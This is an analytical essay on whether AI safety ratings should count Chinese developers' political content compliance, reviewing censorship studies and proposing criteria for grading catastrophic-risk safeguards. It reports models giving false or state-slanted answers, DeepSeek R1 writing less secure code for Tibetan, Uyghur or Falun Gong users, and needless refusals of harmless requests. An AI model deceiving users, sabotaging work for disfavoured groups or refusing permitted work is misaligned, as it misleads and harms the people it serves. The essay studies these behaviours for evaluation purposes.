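The most direct reason to leave content compliance out is that a firm's catastrophic-risk rating should improve only when the firm does more to address that risk. If political compliance can add marks, the rating can improve while the risk stays the same, as Z.ai's would with the seventh domain.

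People who disagree about Chinese policy still distinguish content control from other kinds of safety, so a rater who separates the two isn't imposing a foreign distinction on Chinese firms. An abstract of Rodriguez's *Sihao Huang on the risk that US–China AI competition leads to war* (2024), an interview with a policy researcher, describes Chinese AI regulation as focused mainly on information control and not on safety. Tse, by contrast, told The Cognitive Revolution that the leadership doesn't treat AI "simply as a content control issue", and pointed to China's 2025 emergency response plan, which lists AI risks alongside biological security and natural disasters. Slides by Concordia AI on Chinese safety research also make the distinction. They report that researchers who evaluate models are paying more attention to power-seeking and chemical or biological misuse, and not only to toxicity,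 bias and content security.

A rater that leaves content compliance out also avoids political judgements, such as whether China's rules on heroes and martyrs are legitimate or which of the 31 risks are valid concerns. It still has to draw a line, for example between propaganda for a terrorist group and practical help with an attack. But it can base that line on the size of the harm, which experts can debate without agreeing about the Chinese government.

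Leaving content compliance out of the score is much easier to justify in a rating limited to catastrophic risk than in a general index of corporate responsibility. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute added an indicator on military use of AI, and its reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". A rater that judges a firm's defence contracts can't easily claim that censorship is too political to assess.

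Lastly, Chinese firms might be more willing to take part if content compliance were left out of the score. A company that needs the CAC's approval to launch its products could get into trouble by answering a foreign questionnaire that treats its legal duties as misconduct. It would have less to fear from questions about pathogens or about control over its own models. This is an inference, as no firm has publicly given this reason. It also supports exclusion only over a penalty, since firms would presumably prefer to get credit.

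There is too little data on participation to test the idea. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the Institute's 2026 survey, but neither did xAI or Mistral, so Chinese content rules can't fully explain why companies don't respond.

### What Chinese scholars and firms have said

Specialists in China follow foreign work on AI safety. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, a Concordia AI representative said that Chinese experts kept up with the EU's AI Act and OpenAI's alignment research daily, while foreign specialists often knew very little about work in China. More recently, The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reported that a large Chinese technology company uses an AI agent to read American safety discussions and file a report every day. It also cited Concordia AI's database, which shows Chinese output rising from a couple of safety papers a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month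 by mid-2026. Companies that follow foreign work this closely will probably notice how foreigners grade them.

Some Chinese academics also treat foreign comparisons as useful evidence. A governance centre at Fudan University based an analysis on the *2026 AI Index Report*, a foreign survey of the field. It repeated the finding that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an American rating of how much developers disclose, had fallen from 58 to 40. But citing these figures doesn't show what the centre thinks of safety grades for Chinese firms.

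Very little is on the record about whether content compliance deserves credit. Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, was one of the seven reviewers for the 2026 Index. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether he gave Chinese firms any marks for following the content rules. It would be unfair to assume he did just because he works in Beijing.

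Z.ai's survey answers are the closest available evidence of a company's view. Z.ai reported having a "Safety Center" with at least ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, including jailbreak prevention and classifiers. It didn't separate work on political content from work on dangerous misuse, so its answers don't show how much credit it thinks either deserves. Alibaba and DeepSeek seem to have made no public comment on the question.

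Zhang and Tse are better sources on how Chinese governance works than on how foreigners should grade it. Neither is a detached observer. Geopolitechs, a newsletter written by a friend of Zhang, credits her with contributing to China's consultations on AI regulation. *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023), an interview in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, introduces her as one of two Chinese members of a UN advisory body on AI. Tse's organization, Concordia AI, takes part in national standards committees and helps Chinese laboratories develop safety frameworks. But neither Zhang, in her reported account, nor Tse, in his interview, asks foreign raters to reward content compliance. Tse's case for taking Chinese safety policy seriously depends mainly on the parts of that policy that go beyond content.

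### Problems with leaving it out

Content compliance can still affect a score after a rater drops it from the list of indicators. The Future of Life Institute uses several benchmarks, including AIR-Bench, whose risk categories come from government regulations and company policies. Some of its questions may therefore be political, and a model could gain marks for refusing to answer them. The Institute's reviewers also choose their own weights within each domain, after reading a summary of the relevant Chinese rules. One reviewer could give credit for compliance while another ignored it, and readers could not tell from the published average. To keep compliance out of the score, a rater would have to check the benchmark questions and explicitly tell its reviewers to ignore it.

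Another difficulty is that most people will see only the headline. Axios reported the 2026 results as overall grades, with failures for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A reader could easily take a "safety" grade to cover everything that might be wrong with a product. In its discussion of limitations, the Institute quotes a reviewer who called even the current-harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", but few readers will get that far. A rater could reduce the confusion by calling its score a grade for catastrophic-risk practice, though journalists might shorten the name.

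Leaving political content out of the score can also look like approval of censorship. Suppose a Chinese developer starts testing thoroughly for biological and cyber risks and earns a B from a foreign rater that leaves political content out. The developer could advertise the grade while its chatbot continued to withhold or distort recent history, and customers might not realise that the rater never checked for this. The rater can state beside the grade that it doesn't cover political censorship. That should satisfy readers who want a narrow measure of catastrophic risk, but not anyone who thinks political censorship is itself a harm that a safety rating ought to count.

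## Should political censorship count against a developer?

A rater has to know what a developer's models do, and how often, before it can mark the developer down for political censorship. A model can refuse a question, leave out the politically sensitive part of the answer, state something false, or answer in the government's own terms. Users who get a refusal know that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but they may never notice an omission, a falsehood or an official slant.

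### How often Chinese models censor

Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* has examples of all of these. The press-freedom organisation tested DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. None of the models gave any information about Liu Xiaobo, the writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. When asked to list Chinese Nobel laureates, DeepSeek named several scientists, then deleted the whole answer as it began to write "Liu". DeepSeek also explained the imprisonment of Zhang Zhan, a journalist who had documented the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, without naming her. Qwen called reports of "concentration camps" for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, "baseless speculation".

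Reporters Without Borders gave examples but no rates. The best-known source for rates is a peer-reviewed comparison by two political scientists, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, usually asking each model each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, and Wikipedia pages that it had individually blocked. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese.

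| Model | Tested | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | About 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | About 36% | About 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | About 8% |
| American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

An answer counted as "completely inaccurate" if it failed to convey the key facts, whether it disputed the question, avoided it, or made things up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. That could be a deliberate attempt to hide who he was or an ordinary hallucination, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that models also invent things when they have little training data on a subject. BaiChuan refused far more often than any other model but was about as accurate as the GPT models, so a high refusal rate doesn't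 imply a high rate of falsehoods.

Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, and newer models' answers seem more slanted. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared four models' answers to the same 32 sensitive prompts in Chinese. Human reviewers found propaganda framing in 94% of Qwen's answers and 78% of DeepSeek's. They also found factual errors in 34% of DeepSeek's answers. GLM, a Z.ai model, gave mostly factual answers.

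All six Chinese models also failed the Taiwan sovereignty test in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored 0 out of 10 in both Chinese and English, while MiniMax M2 scored 5 in Chinese and 6 in English. A rater should be careful with this result, because governments dispute Taiwan's status and a model could lose points for taking a side. Questions of fact, such as whether soldiers killed protesters in June 1989, make a fairer test.

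The largest recent test, reported in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used pictures as well as text and collected 21,708 answers from seven Chinese models and two Western ones. It scored refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", such as calling the photograph of a man facing tanks in 1989 "a military parade". The Chinese models produced this framing between 1.6 and 3.2 times as often as the Western ones, depending on which of two AI judges scored the answers. Across four generations of Qwen models, refusals fell while state-aligned framing rose.

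The four Qwen models also differ in size and design, so the trend can't be confidently attributed to company policy. But it is what one would expect under a standard that limits refusals while still forbidding answers that harm the national image. A rater that counted only refusals would have recorded the change as an improvement.

### Training data or deliberate control?

A model can pick up an official slant without anyone at the company intending it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether state control of the media affects models through their training text. In the main experiment, as described in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the researchers took Llama 2, an open Meta model trained on very little Chinese state media, and trained it further on 6,400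 state-scripted news items. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time.

The same influence appears in commercial American models. When the researchers asked the same political questions in Chinese and English, Claude Opus gave the more favourable answer in Chinese 88.2% of the time, and GPT-4o 84%. These audits date from 2023 and 2024, but Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in newer models. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of official framing in every model they tested, including the two Western ones.

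But training data doesn't seem to explain everything. In Pan and Xu's tests, the model's country of origin made much more difference than the language of the question. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, whereas a general difference in data or technical skill should have affected those too. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. Pan and Xu stress that this doesn't prove that regulation caused the difference, and ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain why it refused less.

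Official enforcement reports are more direct evidence. In June 2025, partway through its campaign against the misuse of AI, the CAC reported that the technology firm 360 had improved its blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content, and that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources. BaiChuan's case shows why data and control are hard to separate in China, where regulators also supervise the data.

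Raters can roughly infer the cause of censorship from its form. A slanted or incomplete answer could result from slanted or incomplete training data, but if an answer vanishes from the screen when it reaches a dissident's name, someone must have built a control that removes it.

### Foreign products built on Chinese models

Much of the political content stays in a model's weights when other developers reuse them. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including foreign firms that had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official guidance. The researchers work with the China Media Project. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, a government body, paid for the study.

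One of the foreign firms was Abeja, a Japanese company that has received government grants and built its model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. When asked in Japanese about Xinjiang, the model listed the allegations of abuse alongside the Chinese government's denials. In one answer it described itself as "developed by Alibaba Cloud" and inclined to support Beijing's official position. Another foreign firm's product, NurAI, is a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users that runs on DeepSeek's V3. It gave balanced information when the testers asked in English about the history of Taiwan as "its own country". When they misspelled "its" as "it's", the answer changed to a claim that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times.

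These cases are striking, but the study is qualitative. Colville and colleagues usually asked each question three times, so their results don't show how often an ordinary user would see such answers. They also found that Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered, which partly conflicts with Yang and colleagues' finding that refusals fell from one Qwen generation to the next. The two groups tested different versions, one mainly with text and the other mainly with images. Both found more official framing in the newer models.

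How a company deploys a model matters too. Colville and colleagues compared the downloadable weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with the company's international website. The downloadable model closely followed the official line on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The website, which can search the internet, gave balanced answers to some of the same questions but cut off other answers partway through. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek R1's answers to 100 China-sensitive questions differed markedly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but that answers from a version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. The Amazon result is hard to reconcile with the political content that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found in DeepSeek's weights, though different settings or questions might explain the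 discrepancy.

Few buyers will know any of this. In the first half of 2025, 39% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were built on Qwen, according to Colville and colleagues. Qwen's licences generally don't require a company to disclose that it used the model.

### Political words and insecure code

Censorship may also make a model worse at work that has nothing to do with politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports the American cybersecurity company's tests of R1's weights, run without DeepSeek's filters. The testers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only a phrase in the instructions about who the code was for. R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without such a phrase, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this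 an increase of almost 50%, but its figures give 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write any code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always agreed. Its reasoning sometimes contained a detailed plan for the task before it refused. In a follow-up, R1 built a web application for Uyghurs that looked complete but had no working login check, so anyone could open the administrator's page. An application for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

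The evidence is suggestive, with several weaknesses:

- Each combination of words produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations and doesn't mention adjusting for that number. By a rough calculation, one or two could show a rise this large by chance, though chance is less likely to explain why several related words had the same effect.
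- An AI judge marked the code. It identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 answers that a person also marked.
- The published rates with trigger words are for R1 only. Similar rates for the Western models would show whether they also write worse code for unfamiliar or controversial customers.
- The triggers included the Islamic State, but CrowdStrike gives no separate result for it. That result would help to show whether R1 reacts to Chinese politics in particular or to any group it associates with trouble.

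CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write bad code on purpose. It suggests the cause may be "emergent misalignment", in which training for one narrow behaviour unexpectedly affects others. Political training might have taught R1 to associate certain names with bad things, and those associations might have affected its work for the people named. Nobody has tested this explanation on R1.

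If other researchers confirm the result, even a rater with no interest in free speech should care, because a flaw in an industrial control system can injure people. But such a rater could test code written for different customers and score its flaws, without deducting separately for censorship.

### Censorship as a violation of rights

The most familiar argument for a penalty is that censorship violates people's right to information and expression. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, applies this article to AI in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It notes that the UN's Human Rights Committee considers laws against criticising the authorities incompatible with the covenant. Under the UN's guiding principles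 on business, companies have their own responsibility to respect human rights.

Political censorship can also deprive users of practical information. In July 2025, a scandal broke in China over hundreds of children with lead poisoning from food contaminated with industrial pigments. When Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek about it at the height of the controversy, the chatbot replied that the government's priority was to protect people's lives and health. It was equally vague when asked who was responsible, and its answers would not have helped a parent find out whether a nursery was safe.

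A sceptic can accept all this and still object that a rights violation is not necessarily a safety failure. A safety grade that covered every right would have to include privacy, working conditions and much else, and readers would learn less from it about any one of them. Ranking Digital Rights already grades technology companies on free expression and privacy. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, so a Chinese firm could also say that its state hasn't accepted the standard, although the UN's business principles apply to companies everywhere.

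Another difficulty is that censorship does the most harm where the developer has the least choice. A student in Chengdu who gets an evasive answer about the 1989 Tiananmen protests often can't find a better one, whereas a student in Stockholm can do so in seconds. But in China the law dictates what the chatbot may say. Chinese speakers abroad are somewhere in between. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* warns that biased models expose the diaspora to a kind of manipulation that used to affect mainly people inside China.

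### A model that misstates what it knows

A different argument concerns honesty, because developers partly rely on what a model tells them to find out what it can do and whether it has followed instructions. A model that deceives them could hide a dangerous ability or an unauthorised action. Safety researchers already use political censorship to study deception. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, an AI judge labels each answer about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Xinjiang as truthful, deceptive or a refusal.

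There is some evidence that Chinese models have the information they withhold. Colville and colleagues found that Qwen3 vigorously defended the government's actions in Xinjiang in English, but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in Thai and Hindi. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, R1's written reasoning about Taiwan included "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle", which sounds more like following an instruction than weighing evidence. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also identified an internal feature in both R1 and Qwen3 that the researchers associate with alignment to the Chinese government, though this doesn't show how the feature got there.

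The argument applies more strongly to some forms of censorship than to others. A chatbot that says it can't discuss a subject is withholding information without lying, but one that calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist has failed on honesty if the developer trained it to say so. A rater who cares about honesty should therefore deduct more for official framing than for refusals, and should worry that Qwen seems to be moving from refusals to official framing.

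The main objection is that the model may not be giving false answers knowingly. A model that answers differently in English and Thai may have been trained on different material in the two languages. Even where the developer did train it to give a false answer, the model is doing what the developer wants, whereas safety researchers worry most about models that deceive their developers or operators. A model could repeat the official account of Xinjiang and still report accurately that it had failed a test. Whether political training makes a model more deceptive in other matters is an open question. CrowdStrike's finding hints that such training could have unintended effects elsewhere, but that finding concerned insecure code rather than deception.

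The honesty argument would also lower some American firms' scores. The Oversight Board found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a protest flyer against Xi Jinping on the grounds that it couldn't criticise "any other political leader" either. It then made all five flyers the Board requested against Donald Trump.

### State control of what AI says

Some people who study catastrophic risk also worry that AI could help a government or a small group take and keep power. If hundreds of millions of people get their news and history from chatbots, a government that controls the answers has a powerful means of staying in office. Waight and colleagues conclude that states now have a stronger incentive to control the media, because doing so may also shape what AI models say. A developer that builds and maintains the controls gives the state a means of influence it would otherwise have to build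 itself.

Other governments can use the same method. Colville and colleagues tested a model a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen2.5. In English, the model gave the facts about abuses in prisons the Emirates ran in Yemen, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable. Indian models built on DeepSeek refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record.

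This argument is the hardest to turn into a grade. The Chinese state's control over information is decades older than chatbots, and nobody has measured how much any one developer adds to it. There is also little evidence yet of how slanted answers affect users. Colville and colleagues acknowledge that some people may accept the propaganda while others may reject the facts along with it. The original developer also seems less responsible in the foreign examples, since Alibaba didn't decide what the Emirati model would say about Yemen. By publishing its weights, Alibaba also lets critics of the Chinese government retrain its models, although Colville and colleagues found that retraining usually leaves some official guidance in place.

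A rater that accepts the power argument would also have to apply it to developers outside China. A few American companies supply much of the world's AI, and the US government has shown an interest in what their models say. The argument supports a separate assessment of how easily any state could direct a developer's models, and political censorship would be one part of that assessment.

### Does a penalty grade the firm or the state?

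A Chinese firm can't lawfully offer the mainland public a chatbot that answers freely about June 1989. If a rater deducts marks for this censorship, every Chinese provider loses them and can regain them only by closing the service. Such a deduction would mostly reflect where a firm has its headquarters, so it wouldn't distinguish careful firms from careless ones or give either a reason to improve.

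One reply is that a grade can describe a product without blaming its maker. Someone choosing a chatbot wants to know whether it will mislead them, whatever the reason. Credit-rating agencies often keep a company's rating close to its government's, because a state in trouble can block the company's payments, and they do this without implying that the company is at fault. A rater that gives firms credit for legally required safety tests would also find it hard to justify ignoring harms that the law requires.

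But most readers take a safety grade partly as a judgement of the firm, so it matters how much choice the firm had. The Oversight Board cites a UN principle that companies facing conflicting requirements should "seek ways to honor" human rights. Social media companies sometimes do this by hiding a post only in the country that prohibits it, and some publish figures on government requests. The Board wants AI companies to tell users when a law or government request has shaped an answer. A Chinese firm may not be free to publish its dealings with the CAC, but it could probably tell a user that it can't answer a question, which is better than giving a false answer.

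Firms under the same law also behave differently. In Chinese, Qwen and DeepSeek mostly repeated propaganda on questions that GLM answered factually. Some restrictions seem to go beyond what the rules require. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. The national standard discourages such refusals by including must-answer questions on Chinese geography and culture. The state still bears some responsibility, because vague rules with serious penalties encourage firms to be too cautious.

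The legal excuse is weakest for models offered abroad. The Interim Measures cover services for the mainland public, so they don't require Alibaba to give Japanese developers a model that defends Beijing's record in Xinjiang. A Chinese firm can offer foreigners somewhat freer answers, as Moonshot does on its international website. A firm could reply that the Chinese tests apply to the model's own output, that training a second model for export costs money, and that China's broad national security laws may apply to its staff regardless of what foreign customers want. The first two points are about convenience. The third is more serious, though outsiders can't easily tell how much those laws constrain a firm.

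A blanket penalty for political censorship would therefore be unfair to Chinese firms, but a narrower one could be reasonable. The case for a deduction is strongest when a model makes false statements where a refusal would have satisfied the regulator, when a firm adds restrictions that no rule requires, or when it exports political controls without telling its customers.

### American and European rules

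Any penalty would have to apply to other countries' firms on the same terms. Governments in the United States and Europe also try to influence what AI systems say. A US executive order of July 2025 requires the models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama point out that the order's opening calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology, while its requirements are mostly technical and easy to meet. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and the largest ones to reduce wider social risks. The AI Act adds duties for the most capable models. National regulators in Europe have also criticised chatbots for "biased" voting advice and content "offensive" to government officials.

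| | China | United States (July 2025 order) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All generative AI services for the mainland public | Only models that the federal government buys | Platforms and AI models available in the EU |
| Demand | Uphold core socialist values and keep out prohibited content | Truthful and neutral answers | Act on illegal content and reduce "systemic" risks |
| Consequence for a firm | No launch, correction orders, fines or suspension | Loss of federal sales | Fines, which under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover |
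| Courts | Interpret vague terms broadly | Can strike down rules on speech, and have done so | Can review and annul decisions |
| Publicity | Rules are public, but test questions and keyword lists are not | Vendors disclose specifications and evaluations | Large platforms publish risk assessments |

All three governments influence AI outputs, and all use terms vague enough to make a firm overcautious. Their rules differ more in scope and in what a firm or citizen can do about a bad rule than in the size of the penalty, since European fines can be larger than Chinese ones. An American company can ignore the July 2025 order if it doesn't sell to the government, and it can challenge a speech law in court, as critics of California's deepfake law did successfully. American rules don't prohibit criticism of the president, whereas protecting the political system is one of the main purposes of the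 Chinese rules.

Informal pressure is harder to compare because it leaves less of a record, and American firms sometimes restrict political speech without any known order to do so. In March 2026, the Oversight Board asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. It sent the requests from Australia, in English, with the cloud providers' optional filters switched off. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish political criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and 14% of requests about five that don't (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States).

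| Model | Refusals, restrictive countries | Refusals, permissive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 30% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

On this test, DeepSeek's R1 did about as well as models from Google and Meta, and better than one from Anthropic. The American models had no legal reason to refuse. Gemini 3 Pro refused a request from a user in Australia on the grounds that the content would break Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. Claude more often cited danger to the people involved. The Oversight Board warns that these explanations are unreliable and that it can't identify the cause of the refusals, which could be training data, caution about protests or a deliberate policy. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents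 or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) also groups DeepSeek R1 with an American model, Llama 3.1, as systems that refuse political content with negligible malicious intent.

The comparison changes when all the questions are about China. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models refused requests for help with peaceful political activity in China far more often than American models did. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found no sign that R1 slanted its answers on sensitive American topics. Chinese models are therefore unusual mainly in how they treat the Chinese government, and a rater's choice of countries could determine which firms lose marks. A test limited to China would single out Chinese developers, while one that covered several governments, including the developer's own, would also penalise a model that refused to criticise the King of Thailand and would still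 detect Chinese developers' censorship.

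## How can a rater separate catastrophic-risk practice from content control?

A rater can keep most disputes about censorship out of a catastrophic-risk grade by giving no marks for simply having a filter. Marks should depend on which harm a control is meant to prevent and on the evidence that it works against that harm. The firm's reason for building the control doesn't matter, so an emergency shutdown built to satisfy the CAC can earn credit. A classifier that catches 99% of prohibited content should get no credit if the firm can't say how much of that content was dangerous.

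### Seven questions to ask about any control

| Question | Evidence that earns marks | What the Chinese content assessment asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm does it target? | Results for a named severe harm, such as help with growing a pathogen | One pass rate for 31 risks |
| Is there a written threat model? | An account of who might attack, what they lack and how the model could supply it | A list of prohibited content |
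| Did domain experts write the tests? | Questions by virologists, chemists or security engineers | Annotators who know the relevant laws |
| Has anyone tested it against determined attackers? | Attempts by skilled people with time and tools | Random draws from a question bank |
| What failure rate does the firm tolerate? | A limit for that particular harm, with reasons | Up to 10% across all risks |
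| Can a bad result stop a release? | A written rule, a named decision-maker and, ideally, a past case | Officials can delay a launch, mainly over content |
| Does it hold once the weights are public? | Results for the bare weights, before and after retraining | A test of the model's own output, but not of retrained copies |

The first question is pass-or-fail, because without results for a specific severe harm, good answers to the other six show nothing about catastrophic risk. A firm that passes can earn more or less credit on the other six. A rater who wants numerical weights could ask a panel of experts to divide 100 points among those six. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining many measures into one score, describes this method and recommends it for no more than 10 to 12 indicators, because experts find longer lists too taxing.

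Raters can also draw on existing work. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a step-by-step plan for assessing these safeguards, with a template for developers. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024), an American advocacy group, told NIST that developers should include subject-matter experts in their red-teaming and teach testers the common ways around safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* discusses how test results can inform decisions and gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy.

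Chinese developers could build on procedures already in the Standardization Administration of China's standard. It advises them to write down how they will identify each of the 31 risks when they mark answers, so a firm should be able to report results for each risk. It also requires them to arrange for a new in-house safety assessment after every important model update. A developer could add tests for dangerous capabilities to that assessment and hold back the update if the results were bad.

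DeepSeek's review system would earn little credit on these questions today. It has a standard on weapons and biochemicals, which is a relevant harm, but DeepSeek's in-house test doesn't seem to cover that harm, and DeepSeek doesn't release the system with the model weights. DeepSeek could earn more credit by having biologists and chemists write test questions for that standard, asking outsiders to attack it, and publishing the results separately.

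### Why a 90% pass rate suits some harms and not others

The Chinese standard's 90% pass rate allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. A pass rate is a crude but meaningful measure for common, limited harms. If a chatbot insults people half as often, it insults roughly half as many people, and the provider can respond to complaints and improve the model.

The risk of mass harm depends less on the total number of bad answers than on whether a dangerous one reaches someone able to use it. That person can also keep asking. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of getting a usable answer, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

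| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Real attempts aren't independent. A model that refuses one wording may refuse similar ones, and an attacker learns from each refusal. A weapons project also needs many correct answers, so one lapse rarely leads to catastrophe. Even so, a safeguard that fails once in ten attempts would barely slow a patient attacker.

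The test sample is also too small to show that dangerous failures are rare. Suppose a Chinese developer used all 50 of its required questions on "other prohibited content" to ask about weapons. A random draw of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would include about 25 of them. If the model handled all 25 correctly, its true failure rate on such questions could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions without a single failure.

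Developers outside China have the same difficulty, because their tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of questions while their models answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to learn more from a small test. It estimated how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer, rather than recording whether the model refused it once. Many questions that the model nearly always refused still had a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The paper then used the pattern among the ten most dangerous questions to predict how dangerous the worst question in a much larger set would be.

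The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The forecasts are useful for deciding where to test further, but too imprecise to certify a model as safe.

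The method also assumes that the test questions resemble what users will ask. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that a forecast can go wrong when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. A Chinese question bank with no weapons questions is an extreme case, and no statistical method could use its results to predict how a model would answer such questions.

Western benchmarks often rely on simple pass rates too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail proportions. Just 36 distinguished harms by severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

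Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often users make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful ones. Because hateful requests are also nearly three times as common, the model would answer about 69 of them per million queries, compared with 11 about self-harm. Weighting by frequency is sensible for everyday harms, but on its own it would give pathogens almost no weight because so few users ask about them. A rater therefore also needs to account for severity, as Yu and colleagues recommend.

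### Does the model refuse the right requests?

A model that refuses everything would get full marks on a test containing only dangerous requests. The test therefore also needs harmless requests that look similar, so the rater can see whether the model tells them apart.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) built such a test for biology in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set kept the task the same but changed the target from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from an even more tightly controlled organism. They also wrote 15 requests with an openly harmful aim, which any well-designed model should refuse, and put each to 19 models five times. The table gives the results for all six Chinese models and some of the others.

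| Model | Refusals of openly harmful requests (out of 75) |
|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi K2.6 | 75 |
| Z.ai GLM-5 | 55 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 54 |
| Alibaba Qwen3 Next | 36 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 and Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 | 75 each |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Mini | 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1 |

The six Chinese developers work under the same content rules, yet their models' refusals range from 1 in 75 to 75 in 75. This is direct evidence that compliance with those rules is a poor guide to how a model handles biological misuse. The evidence is limited because the testers used only 15 requests and worked through public interfaces, which may lack the filters in the firms' own Chinese services.

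Kimi's perfect result is also less impressive than it looks, because the model refused about 95% of the 141 protein-design requests in the main test. Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate for the riskiest targets minus the rate for harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusals.

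A rater should check the test items before adopting J. The riskiest targets in the main test came with a legitimate research purpose, so some refusals that raise a model's J may have blocked useful work. The researchers' employer, Applied Scientific Intelligence, is mainly concerned with refusals that interrupt biological research. A better measure for catastrophic risk would compare refusals of openly harmful requests with refusals of harmless ones.

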